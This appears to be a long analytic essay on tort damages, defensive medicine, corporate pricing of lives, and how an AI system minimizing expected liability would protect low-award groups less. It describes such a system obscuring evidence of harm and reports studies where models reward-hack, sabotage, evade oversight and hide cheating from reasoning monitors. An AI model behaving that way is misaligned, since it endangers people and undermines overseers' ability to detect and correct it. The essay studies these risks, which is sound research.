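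Both resemble what can go wrong with a proxy objective. The scan lowers the doctor's risk of being blamed without making the patient healthier, and someone else usually pays for it. It also leaves a record she can show a court, which ten more minutes of listening to the patient may not.

In surveys, many doctors report practicing defensively, but it is hard to measure how much of their care is defensive. The US military's health system provided an unusual test. During the period studied, active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice, but other patients could:

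| Patient | Treated on a base | Treated at a civilian facility |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the care of active-duty patients on base, where they could not sue, and off base, where they could. They used other patients, who could sue in both places, to estimate how much of the gap came from differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients off base.

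By both methods, spending on hospital inpatients was about 5 percent lower when they couldn't sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and that patients who couldn't sue received 22 percent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to the hospital.

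This suggests that doctors gave some of the extra care to avoid lawsuits. But the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other doctors and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. Removing liability completely is also a much bigger change than capping damages.

Studies of ordinary tort reform are less consistent. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work a hospital association funded, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce the amount of medical care without making patients worse off. But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, where one would expect defensive medicine to be most common. For procedures around childbirth, such as cesarean sections, they counted 10 findings that tort reform reduced use, 10 that it increased use and 30 null results.

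### Damages caps and patient safety

If hospitals followed liability prices, they would also make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) tested this with hospital records from 31 states. Five of them, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black compared these states with the other 26, using 22 measures of events that good care can often prevent.

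*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that preventable harmful events became 16 percent more common after the caps, while malpractice payments per physician fell by 31 percent. If the caps caused both changes, each 10 percent cut in payments led to roughly 5 percent more preventable harm. The increase was gradual and occurred in non-fatal events.

Needleman, who argues against California's cap, thinks this study is the most likely to detect a deterrent effect if there is one. It is large, follows the same states before and after the caps, and combines many rare events. But only five states adopted caps, and they did so at around the same time. In an earlier draft, Zabinski and Black accepted that some other change in health care or regulation could have caused the rise.

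There are also good reasons to expect a weaker effect. Engstrom points out that few injured patients sue, that insurance pays most claims, and that a doctor's premiums usually don't depend on her own record. Doctors also have moral and professional reasons to avoid hurting people, regardless of liability. Fear of lawsuits may even make hospitals less safe if it leads staff to hide their mistakes.

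Many other studies have failed to find an effect. A 2020 review by Mello and colleagues covered 37 studies and concluded that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of malpractice claims and better care. Needleman correctly replies that a noisy study can miss a real effect. He also says that in all but one of the studies the estimates pointed toward worse care when liability fell, but that is hard to reconcile with Courtemanche and Garuccio's count of six findings that limits on joint and several liability improved outcomes around childbirth, and none that they worsened them.

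Frakes and Jena (2014) offer an explanation for the null results in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* They found that caps had little effect on deaths from selected conditions, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening or injuries to mothers in childbirth. They could rule out all but small effects. Not having a cap lowered hospital deaths from those conditions by about 2 percent at most.

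Doctors mostly meet the malpractice standard by doing what other doctors do. A change in damages therefore gives a doctor who follows common practice little reason to change her care, except to guard against a court's mistake. For this reason, Frakes and Jena also studied states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice. The quality of care improved substantially where the switch raised the standard, and did not fall where the switch lowered it.

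These doctors responded more to what the law required of them than to the damages they might owe. That weakens the case that people simply follow liability prices and fits the earlier distinction between a system that obeys the law and one that minimizes payments. If most human injurers behave like these doctors, their response to unequal damages may do less harm than Porat's model of a driver in two neighborhoods implies.

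### What companies choose to build

Companies are a closer comparison with AI developers than individual doctors are, because they make design decisions that affect many people at once. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, describe how liability should affect those decisions. Let *b* be the profit a company expects from a technology, *r* the chance that it injures someone, and *H* the expected legal cost of an injury. Replacing an old technology with a new one changes the company's profit, before research costs, by

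*(b*<sub>new</sub> *− b*<sub>old</sub>*) + (r*<sub>old</sub> *− r*<sub>new</sub>*) × H*.

When *H* rises, safer inventions become more attractive and riskier ones less so. The formula also implies that a company has less reason to make a product safer if its likely victims would receive small awards.

Galasso and Luo found that caps on noneconomic damages in malpractice cases were associated with 15 percent fewer patents for medical devices. The drop was largest in fields where doctors face the most claims, which suggests that doctors had become less interested in equipment that would help them avoid mistakes. The caps did not reduce the number of the most valuable patents, so the loss to patients may be proportionally smaller than the drop in patents.

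In another case, companies stopped supplying a useful product. After the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had sold it raw materials for only a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. The cost of being sued, even without being found liable, led many suppliers to leave the market, and patents for other implants fell sharply.

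These studies show that liability influences what companies develop and sell, but not that companies give less protection to people whose deaths would cost the company less.

### The Ford and General Motors memos

The most famous evidence that companies price lives is a Ford memo that the magazine *Mother Jones* published in 1977. The memo compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the value of the lives saved. Ford's Pinto, a small car from the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could leak and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Many people have since wrongly believed that Ford used the memo to decide that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the car.

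Two Ford employees wrote the memo in 1973 for the federal agency that regulates car safety, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from the whole American industry, and did not concern rear-end collisions. The employees estimated that a fix would cost $11 per vehicle, or about $137 million in total. It would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, and they valued these benefits at $49.5 million.

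The figure of $200,000 per death came from the agency's estimate of what a road death cost society, mostly in lost production. It was the same for every victim and was not a forecast of what Ford would pay in court. The law professor Gary Schwartz made these corrections in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He also pointed out that the judge in the best-known Pinto trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, had kept the memo out of evidence.

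The corrections don't clear Ford. The case concerned a woman who died and a 13-year-old boy who was severely burned. The jury heard that Ford knew about the danger and could have reduced it for a few dollars per car. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

General Motors had a similar document, written in 1973 by a GM engineer named Edward Ivey. He assumed that fuel fires killed up to 500 people a year in GM vehicles, valued each death at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million GM vehicles on the road, which gave about $2.40 per vehicle. He also wrote that no real price can be put on a human life. Plaintiffs argued that the memo had helped managers decide how much to spend on safer fuel systems, but GM said the memo had played no part in design.

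A Los Angeles jury saw Ivey's memo in 1999, in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. It awarded them more than $100 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

Both memos show that engineers put a price on deaths, and that a jury can interpret a number very differently from how it was intended. But each memo used a single price for all victims, so neither is an example of a company protecting some people less because their deaths cost less.

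### How jurors treat companies that price lives

Viscusi tested this reaction in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a carmaker that had left out a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Participants were more likely to punish the company, and punished it more heavily, when it had made this comparison.

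Participants awarded higher punitive damages when the company had used a higher value per life, although a company might expect more lenient treatment for valuing lives generously. Viscusi thinks jurors take the company's number as a starting point and then choose a larger sum to get the company's attention. Mock jurors don't deliberate for days or hear weeks of evidence, so the sizes of their awards mean little, but the direction of the effect matches what happened to General Motors.

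A company that counts only compensation can therefore badly underestimate what it will pay. Suppose adding a $10 part to each of a million cars would prevent 20 deaths, and the company expects to pay $300,000 per death. The part costs $10 million and saves $6 million in expected payments, so leaving it out seems to save $4 million. But if there is more than a 3.2 percent chance that a jury will see the calculation and award $125 million in punitive damages, adding the part is cheaper. If the company expects a judge to cut the award to $3.5 million, as in *Grimshaw*, leaving the part out is cheaper even if punitive damages are certain.

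Jurors' anger also gives companies a reason to avoid such calculations altogether. Avoiding them protects nobody and makes a company less likely to discover which safety improvements would save the most lives.

### From doctors and carmakers to AI systems

Doctors and companies respond to liability, most clearly in the tests doctors order and the products companies develop, but the effect of lower damages on injuries remains uncertain. Only a few studies have examined whether lower damages for a group lead to less protection for it.

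These results could understate what would happen if an AI system minimized expected liability. Doctors have a conscience, they know little about how much a patient's family might recover, and their insurer pays the claim. Such a system would lack a conscience, and it might have much better information about how much the family would recover.

AI developers may also respond more to damages than doctors do. Galasso and Luo expect liability for driving accidents to shift from drivers to manufacturers as cars become autonomous, and a manufacturer can use data from its whole fleet to adjust how its cars behave. If Frakes and Jena are right that settled custom protects doctors from changes in damages, AI developers should have less protection, because they have had little time to establish customs that courts would accept.

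The results could also overstate the danger. An AI system trained to follow firm safety rules has no reason to react to a damages cap, and its developer may worry more about regulators or bad publicity than about lawsuits. How well the human evidence applies to AI depends mainly on whether the system's objective includes expected damages payments and how heavily it weights them.

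## What would an AI system do if it optimized against these prices?

Suppose an AI system's objective does include expected damages, and its only other term is the cost of safety. We can use a small model to work out whom such a system would protect.

### A model with two groups

A company lets the system decide how much to spend on the safety of two groups of people, A and B. If it spends *x* on a group, the expected number of deaths in that group is

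*N × e*<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>.

*N* is the number of people in a group who would die if nothing were spent on safety, and *k* reflects how expensive it is to make the group safer. The example uses *N* = 100 and *k* = $20 million for both groups. With these values, each additional $13.9 million spent on a group halves its remaining deaths, so the first few million save many more lives than the last few.

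A death leads to a payment with probability *q*, and the award is *D*, so the expected liability for each death is *qD*. The system minimizes safety spending plus expected payments:

*x + qD × N × e*<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>.

Suppose *R* deaths remain. Another dollar of spending prevents *R/k* deaths and saves the company *qD × R/k* dollars in payments. The system keeps spending until this saving has fallen to one dollar. At that point

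*R = k / (qD)*.

The remaining deaths in each group are therefore inversely proportional to its expected liability. If that liability is half as large, twice as many of the group's members die.

In group A, 80 percent of deaths lead to a payment and the award is $5 million, so the expected liability is $4 million per death. In group B, 40 percent of deaths lead to a payment and the award is $500,000, so the expected liability is $200,000 per death. The system spends about $59.9 million on group A, which leaves 5 deaths. It spends nothing on group B, because even the first dollar would save only a dollar in expected payments. As a result, 100 people die in group B, and the total is 105 deaths. If the company split the same money equally, about 22 people would die in each group, or about 45 in total.

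These prices are invented, but the 20-fold gap between them is close to the 23-fold gap between the employed woman and the retired woman in the earlier example. The chances of payment in that example were also invented.

When the system has to endanger one group or the other, it chooses the option with the lower total price. It would accept up to 20 deaths in group B to avoid one in group A, since 20 × $200,000 is $4 million. If Casey's self-driving car had to hit either one person from group A or 19 people from group B, it would hit the 19.

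### Low prices and unequal prices

Damages can be too low for everyone, or they can be lower for some people than for others. Suppose every death does $10 million of harm, whoever dies. The table shows what the system would do if the company expected to pay that much per death, and if the company expected to pay less.

| Expected payment per death (A, B) | Spending on A | Spending on B | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Total deaths |
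|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, $10 million | $78.2 million | $78.2 million | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $1 million, $1 million | $32.2 million | $32.2 million | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| $0.89 million, $0.89 million | $30.0 million | $30.0 million | 22 | 22 | 45 |
| $4 million, $0.2 million | $59.9 million | $0 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

Cutting both prices from $10 million to $1 million multiplies the deaths in each group by ten. The company takes less care but still treats the groups alike. With unequal prices, group A is safer than it would be at $1 million, while five times as many people die in group B. Someone looking only at group A would conclude that liability was working quite well.

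The company spends the same amount on safety in the last two rows. The uniform price of $0.89 million is less than half the average of the two unequal prices, yet it results in 60 fewer deaths. How evenly liability prices lives can therefore matter more than the average price.

Raising all damages would save lives but would not make protection equal. If courts doubled every award, deaths would fall from 5 to 2.5 in group A and from 100 to 50 in group B.

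### When the result no longer holds

The inverse relationship holds only down to an expected liability of *k/N*, which is $200,000 in the example. Below that, the system spends nothing, so a lower price can't cause more deaths. Group B is exactly at this threshold.

The result also depends on how quickly the returns on safety spending diminish. If deaths fell according to *N / (1 + x/k)* instead, the remaining deaths would be inversely proportional to the square root of expected liability. The system would then leave 22 deaths in group A and 100 in group B, a ratio of about 4.5 to one instead of 20 to one.

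Group B would do much better if the same precautions protected everyone. Suppose the money buys better brakes, which prevent deaths in both groups. The system then adds the two prices and spends $60.9 million, only $1 million more than it spent on group A alone, and about 5 deaths remain in each group. Unequal prices are most dangerous when a system can protect people separately, for example by choosing routes, assigning nurses to wards or deciding who receives a warning.

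Group B also benefits if the system can't tell the groups apart. Suppose it can predict that deaths in one group will cost the company more than deaths in the other, but not which group. The expected payment is then $2.1 million per death in each group, and the system spends $94 million in total and leaves 19 deaths. Once it can tell which group is which, it saves the company about $34 million in spending and payments, and 86 more people die. An AI system that predicts awards well could therefore do more damage than a human manager with the same objective who could only guess at them roughly.

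The calculation so far assumes that the company pays whenever a claim succeeds, however careful it was. A negligence rule can widen the gap between the groups. Suppose courts require the company to spend $78.2 million on safety for each group, the best level of care if each death is valued at $10 million, and excuse it from paying damages if it does. For group A, meeting this standard costs slightly less than ignoring it, which would cost $79.9 million ($59.9 million in safety and $20 million in expected payments). For group B, ignoring the standard costs only $20 million, all in expected payments. The system therefore meets the standard for group A, where 2 people die, and ignores it for group B, where 100 do. This is the same pattern as in Porat's two neighborhoods. A court that discovered such a deliberate choice might add punitive damages.

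### Values that the objective leaves out

Some deaths have no price, either because nobody can claim for them or because nobody can trace their cause. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a robot whose objective leaves out some of the features of the world that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep improving one feature without eventually making another worse.

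They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to improve a feature in the objective.

Suppose nobody in group B could ever claim, and the company already spends about $30 million on each group. A system that had to divide this budget would move all of it to group A, taking away protection that group B already had. Deaths would fall from 22 to 5 in group A and rise from 22 to 100 in group B.

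The lowest possible value of a feature might still be tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, every fixed objective that leaves something out eventually makes the person worse off.

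Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system further reduces diversity and well-being.

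The theorem assumes that the robot optimizes as far as it can and that its objective never changes. Companies rarely optimize that far, and managers can step in when they see a bad result, so the theorem is a poor guide to how quickly a real system would cause harm. It also doesn't apply directly to people whose deaths cost the company little, because the objective still gives them some weight. It does fit deaths that cost the company nothing, such as those from untraceable pollution or from a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

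In the same model, the robot becomes useful again if it leaves the missing features unchanged, or if the person regularly updates its objective. Both solutions are demanding. For the first, designers would have to protect a large set of features that they may not be able to list. For the second, the robot would have to change the world slowly enough for people to react, waste no resources, and let people update its objective.

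An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a system even slightly for a step toward its goal, as well as for the goal itself, can cause severe misalignment. In the main example, the system gets a large reward for reaching the goal but then earns little for a long time, so it averages more reward by staying at the intermediate step and collecting a small reward indefinitely. Similarly, a safety system that earned a little credit for every document showing the company had been careful might keep producing documents instead of preventing injuries.

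### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

The closest documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use prediction algorithms to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

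The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Suppose two people are equally ill, and one will receive $10,000 of treatment while the other, who has trouble getting appointments, will receive $6,000. A program that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 would accept only the first. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the second person's care will in fact cost $6,000.

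The full article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, cites industry estimates that such tools assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In a *Nature* comment in the same collection, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that treatment people can't get is by definition cheaper. Similarly, a death costs little in liability when the family can't find a lawyer.

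Hiding age and income from a liability-minimizing system is unlikely to solve this, because other information can reveal them. Lemley and Casey give the example of a parole algorithm that has to ignore race but uses the street where someone grew up, which can indicate race if the neighborhood was segregated. A delivery company's system could likewise learn which streets produce expensive claims without seeing residents' salaries.

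The researchers who studied the health care algorithm then retrained it to predict a combination of health and cost. According to HealthExec, this reduced the bias by 84 percent. They concluded that this kind of bias can be fixed, because it came from what the algorithm was trained to predict.

The case shows that a money measure can look accurate and still direct help away from people who need it, without anyone intending that. It is weaker evidence about a system that minimizes payments. The health care algorithm only ranked patients and had no way to reduce the cost of their care, but a system that controls vehicles, staff or records could lower its expected payments in several ways.

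### Making harm harder to prove

Expected liability falls when fewer people die, but also when fewer deaths lead to a payment. In the two-group model, halving the chance of a payment in group A would save the company $13.9 million. The system would cut safety spending by that amount, and deaths would rise from 5 to 10. In group B, where the system already spends nothing on safety, halving the chance of a payment would save $10 million.

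A system could lower liability payments without lying. A hospital's system could write shorter notes, which would give an expert less evidence of a mistake. A factory's system could choose risks that are hard to trace, such as pollution, over risks that leave an obvious victim. If training rewarded low payments, a system could pick up these habits simply because they lowered payments, as the drone learned to leave its circle.

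Lemley and Casey expect the people who build and train robots to have similar incentives. A car owner who had changed the software to put his own safety ahead of pedestrians' would want to hide the change. Lemley and Casey note that corporate cover-ups often fail because many people take part in them, though Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests went on for about a decade. A company that relied on AI systems might need fewer people to take part in a cover-up.

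Shavell's remedy of multiplying damages when only some injurers pay could partly offset this. Lemley and Casey think machines would respond to it more predictably than people, since machines can easily multiply a large penalty by a small probability. But courts would need to estimate how many harms go undetected, which is hard for a new technology. Larger penalties can also make injurers try harder to avoid detection.

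A developer that penalized a system whenever its records mentioned a legal risk might get cleaner records without safer conduct. This is analogous to a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Pressure on the model's written reasoning made cheating-related terms 61 percent rarer, but the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

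### Prices that nobody writes down

A company has a reason to keep dollar figures for different victims out of its software, because a plaintiff's lawyer might find them. But Lemley and Casey point out that a robot may need a number for the value of a life to take deaths into account at all. They also see a possible feedback loop, because putting a price on a harm may change how a jury views the company and therefore how much the company has to pay for that harm.

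In the two-group model, the company saves about $34 million by telling the groups apart. A jury that saw the two prices might impose punitive damages of $1.1 billion, the reduced sum in the General Motors case. If the chance of such an award is just over 3 percent, its expected cost cancels the saving.

This threat is weaker when a system has learned the prices in training. Lemley and Casey note that the systems that predict best are often the hardest to interpret, and that people may be able to show that decisions were unlawful only afterward, from the uneven results. In the model, 5 deaths in group A and 100 in group B would be easy to notice. But a small company might expect one death every 20 years in group A and one a year in group B, and no one could see the pattern from a single lawsuit over a death in group B.

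Jurors' anger could also discourage developers from choosing a better design, one that openly gives every life the same high value. In the experiments with mock jurors, companies that had put a high value on life faced larger punitive awards than companies that had used a low one. A developer that chose this design could therefore face more anger than one whose system had learned unequal values that nobody stated.

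### Would unequal weights carry over to other tasks?

If a system learned to value some people less, and not just to avoid payments, it could protect them less even where nobody could sue. Suppose a developer trains a model to plan delivery routes with the lowest expected liability, and a government agency that is immune from lawsuits later uses it to decide whom to warn first about a flood. The model might put retired people last.

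Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. In the experiment that drew attention to the problem, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes, and it began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

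A model trained to predict awards for a law firm could treat the numbers as facts about courts, while a model trained to choose whom to protect, with a better score for protecting people with larger awards, learns to act on them. The security-course result suggests that the second kind of training is more likely to affect other behavior, even if both use the same court cases.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also suggests that the spread comes from a pattern of internal activity that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. Spreading the same amount of bad training data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. Court awards cover many kinds of accidents, so this last result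 is a reason for concern, but it comes from one fairly small model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effects were broad but uneven across test questions. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would become misaligned. Researchers still disagree about the cause and how to measure the misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that the measured amount changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

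Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, are more relevant, because a system that lowers payments without preventing harm would be doing something similar. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other models on programming tasks where cheating was possible. These models also cheated on new tasks with a different structure, but the researchers didn't find the same extreme misbehavior.

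The stakes can also change between training and use. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised how often models evaded oversight to cheat, from 23 to 50 percent. All the tasks were artificial, and the models only had to generalise between tasks with a similar structure.

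Together, these experiments are stronger evidence that a particular habit spreads to similar tasks than that a model becomes malicious in general. A habit of valuing lives by unequal prices would be harmful even without general malice, because a model could be polite, truthful and opposed to violence and still send help to retired people last.

None of these experiments trained a model on unequal prices for lives. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model to choose whom to protect from the same traffic accidents, one to minimize expected damages and the other to minimize deaths. They would then give both copies tasks with no legal exposure, such as planning flood warnings or assigning ambulances, and change only the age, income or nationality of the people in need. The original model would have to do the same tasks, because it might already favor some groups.

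## Is there a better objective than liability?

Lawmakers could change what courts award so that payments follow harm more closely. Developers could also train AI systems on something other than payments, such as legal duties, human judgments or a fixed value for every life. Each change would correct some unequal prices, but most would leave others in place, and some could create new ones.

### Reforming the law for everyone

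Boeglin considers the objection that an AI system guided by law would copy the law's flaws. He answers that lawmakers should then fix the law for everyone, because he sees no reason for AI systems to follow different rules from people. This answer is sensible for much of tort law. If a hospital has less financial reason to protect retired patients, those patients are in danger whether a manager or an AI system decides how many nurses work on their ward, and a better damages rule would help in both cases.

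The case for reforming liability law is strongest for rules that are hard to defend even as compensation, such as Florida's bar on adult children's claims for grief. It is weaker for lost earnings, where unequal awards can compensate families correctly and still be a bad guide to whom a machine should protect. Reform is also slow. New York's governor has vetoed four versions of the Grieving Families Act, and developers have to train their models under the current law in the meantime.

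*Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) proposed keeping compensation for survivors and adding damages for the victim's own loss, which is the enjoyment of life that the dead person would have had. Most states leave out this "hedonic" loss. Posner and Sunstein would start from the value of a statistical life, which the Environmental Protection Agency then put at $6 million. The defendant could pay this part of the damages to the government instead of the family.

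Posner and Sunstein illustrate the difference with *Thomas v. Hilburn*, a Mississippi case about the death of a 75-year-old man. The jury awarded his son $300,000. The defendant wanted to pay only $66,311 for lost income and a few thousand dollars for expenses, but the appeals court refused, because Mississippi then allowed damages for hedonic loss. Posner and Sunstein think their method would have produced an award of a few million dollars.

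Michael Pressman also argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that leaving the victim's lost years out of damages gives people too little reason to avoid causing deaths. He accepts that the omission might not be a mistake if the only aim is to compensate for past losses, since nobody can compensate the dead.

The next table applies the proposal to the three deaths in the earlier worked example. Posner and Sunstein would adjust the added $6 million for each person's wealth, life expectancy and similar factors. The last column therefore shows only a quarter of that amount added for the woman who was out of work, in proportion to her income, and 38 percent for the retired woman, in proportion to her discounted remaining years.

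| Victim | Current damages | With $6 million added | With an adjusted sum added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | $1.34 million | $7.34 million | $7.34 million |
| Out of work | $0.52 million | $6.52 million | $2.02 million |
| Retired | $0.29 million | $6.29 million | $2.57 million |

A flat addition almost closes the gaps. The employed woman's death would cost 17 percent more than the retired woman's, instead of 4.7 times as much. The adjustments also raise all three awards, but the employed woman's award goes from 2.6 to 3.6 times that of the woman out of work. A system that had to choose between those two women would have a stronger financial reason to protect the employed woman first.

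Posner and Sunstein would also generally value a foreigner's life at the figure for that person's country. They cite estimates of $9.7 million for Japan and $0.8 million for South Korea, from studies published in the early 1990s. They argue that workers who would pay $20 to avoid a risk are worse off if a safety rule removes it but lowers their pay by $30. That is true when the people at risk bear the cost of safety, but not when a foreign company keeps the money saved by forgoing it, as in the earlier pollution case.

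Even an imperfect reform could prevent many deaths. In the earlier model, a company that minimized its costs let 5 people die in group A and 100 in group B. If courts added a flat $6 million to every award, about 2 people would die in group A and 8 in group B. The remaining gap comes mainly from group B's lower chance of being paid. That chance might also rise, because lawyers who turn down a $287,000 claim would have good reason to accept one worth $6.3 million.

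None of this helps with disasters that leave nobody to sue or that cost more than a company can pay. Weil proposes charging companies for those risks earlier, through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents. Suppose an AI system creates a risk of catastrophe with an expected harm of $1 billion, and there is a 5 percent chance that the same fault first causes a smaller accident whose victims sue and win. If the court would then add $20 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected payment rises by $1 billion, which equals the expected harm. Weil would also make developers strictly liable for some harms and require them to carry insurance.

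Weil's proposal would change the law greatly. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that hasn't happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore set higher punitive damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced that risk.

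### Learning duties instead of awards

A developer could train a system on what the law requires people to do rather than on what courts make them pay. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis system that follows the legal standard of care and the laws on informed consent and discrimination. These rules should be less distorted than damages awards. Porat found no decision that allowed drivers to take less care in poor neighborhoods, and Nay's labels recorded whether a court disapproved of an action, regardless of the sum at stake.

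Courts can also demand more care than an industry usually takes. Boeglin cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which a court found it unreasonable to send out a tugboat without a radio, although few tugs carried one. A system that learned from such cases wouldn't conclude that a precaution was unnecessary just because most of an industry didn't take it.

Anti-discrimination law addresses unequal treatment more directly. American law forbids discrimination by race, sex or disability in many settings, but it generally doesn't forbid treating people differently because they are poor. A delivery company that sends its worst drivers to a poor neighborhood might therefore break no discrimination law, unless this also disadvantages a protected group in a way the law covers.

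The Hand formula can also reintroduce the distortion, because it doesn't specify how to measure the size of the loss, *L*, and an AI system that applies it has to estimate *L* somehow. Suppose a precaution costs $10,000 and removes a 1 percent chance of a death. If *L* is $10 million for everyone, the expected loss is $100,000, and the duty of care requires the precaution. If the system estimates *L* from awards, the expected loss is $13,430 for the employed woman and $2,870 for the retired woman, so it would conclude that it has a duty to protect the first but not the second.

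A developer could prevent this by supplying *L* separately, but the choice of cases can still skew what the system learns. Old patients seldom file claims, so court opinions contain relatively few examples of careless treatment of old people. A system could learn the right general rule and still be worse at recognizing violations in nursing homes than elsewhere.

A small experiment published online suggests that models don't always apply the duty of care even when they know it. The researcher described five everyday plans or situations to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 and asked for their opinion. In a second version, the user asked for guidance based only on the law of negligence. Each model answered each version 100 times at its main test setting. The researcher scored the answers from 1, for advising against the plan, to 5, for approving it.

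Mentioning negligence lowered the average score by 0.58 points. The largest change came when a user planned to throw bags of broken glass into a dumpster. Claude's average fell from 4 to 1, because it considered the danger to sanitation workers only when the user mentioned negligence. The researcher considered it clearly careless to patch a friend's leaking roof by hammering new shingles over the old ones, but Grok's score for that plan stayed close to 4.

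The experiment tested advice, not actions, and the researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to help score the answers, including its own. A lower score doesn't always mean better legal advice. For example, Gemini may have been too cautious about a plan to throw a football to a young fan. Most importantly here, the experiment didn't vary who was in danger. Researchers could test for unequal care by keeping the broken-glass scenario the same and changing only the person who empties the dumpster, from a well-paid city employee to an undocumented worker paid in cash.

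One of the five situations also shows that the law sometimes requires very little. Lightning has struck a neighbor's tree, which now leans toward the neighbor's property, and the user is afraid to go outside. All four models nearly always approved of staying indoors, and the researcher saw no legal duty to warn the neighbor. But a phone call would take almost no effort and could save his life. Kolt and colleagues see legal alignment as a complement to other methods.

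### One value for every life

A developer could give every death the same large weight instead of estimating *L* from awards. The system's decisions would then no longer reflect the financial effect of age, earnings, nationality or the chance of a claim. In the two-group model, valuing each death at $10 million leaves 2 deaths in each group.

*Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) explains why some people support using one value for everyone in government decisions. They argue that it respects people's equality, treats harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, and avoids the insult of officially pricing some lives lower. Others object strongly, and Posner and Sunstein's article gives some of the reasons. People care more about avoiding some kinds of death, such as a painful death from cancer, and old people may be willing to pay less to avoid a risk than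 people in their thirties. Posner and Sunstein would let regulators use different values for different groups.

They acknowledge that a single number protects agencies from groups lobbying for a higher value for themselves. This advantage matters at least as much for AI developers. A company that accepted separate values could face pressure from customers who wanted their own passengers or patients to count for more, and outsiders would find it hard to see the result.

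Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, recommends that companies use the regulators' value for a life (then $9.1 million in transportation) when they decide how safe to make their products. Writing after General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, he blames the company's failure to think systematically about safety on the courts, which had punished earlier risk analyses. He therefore wants legal protection for such analyses, which would address jurors' tendency to punish a company for putting a price on life, even a high one.

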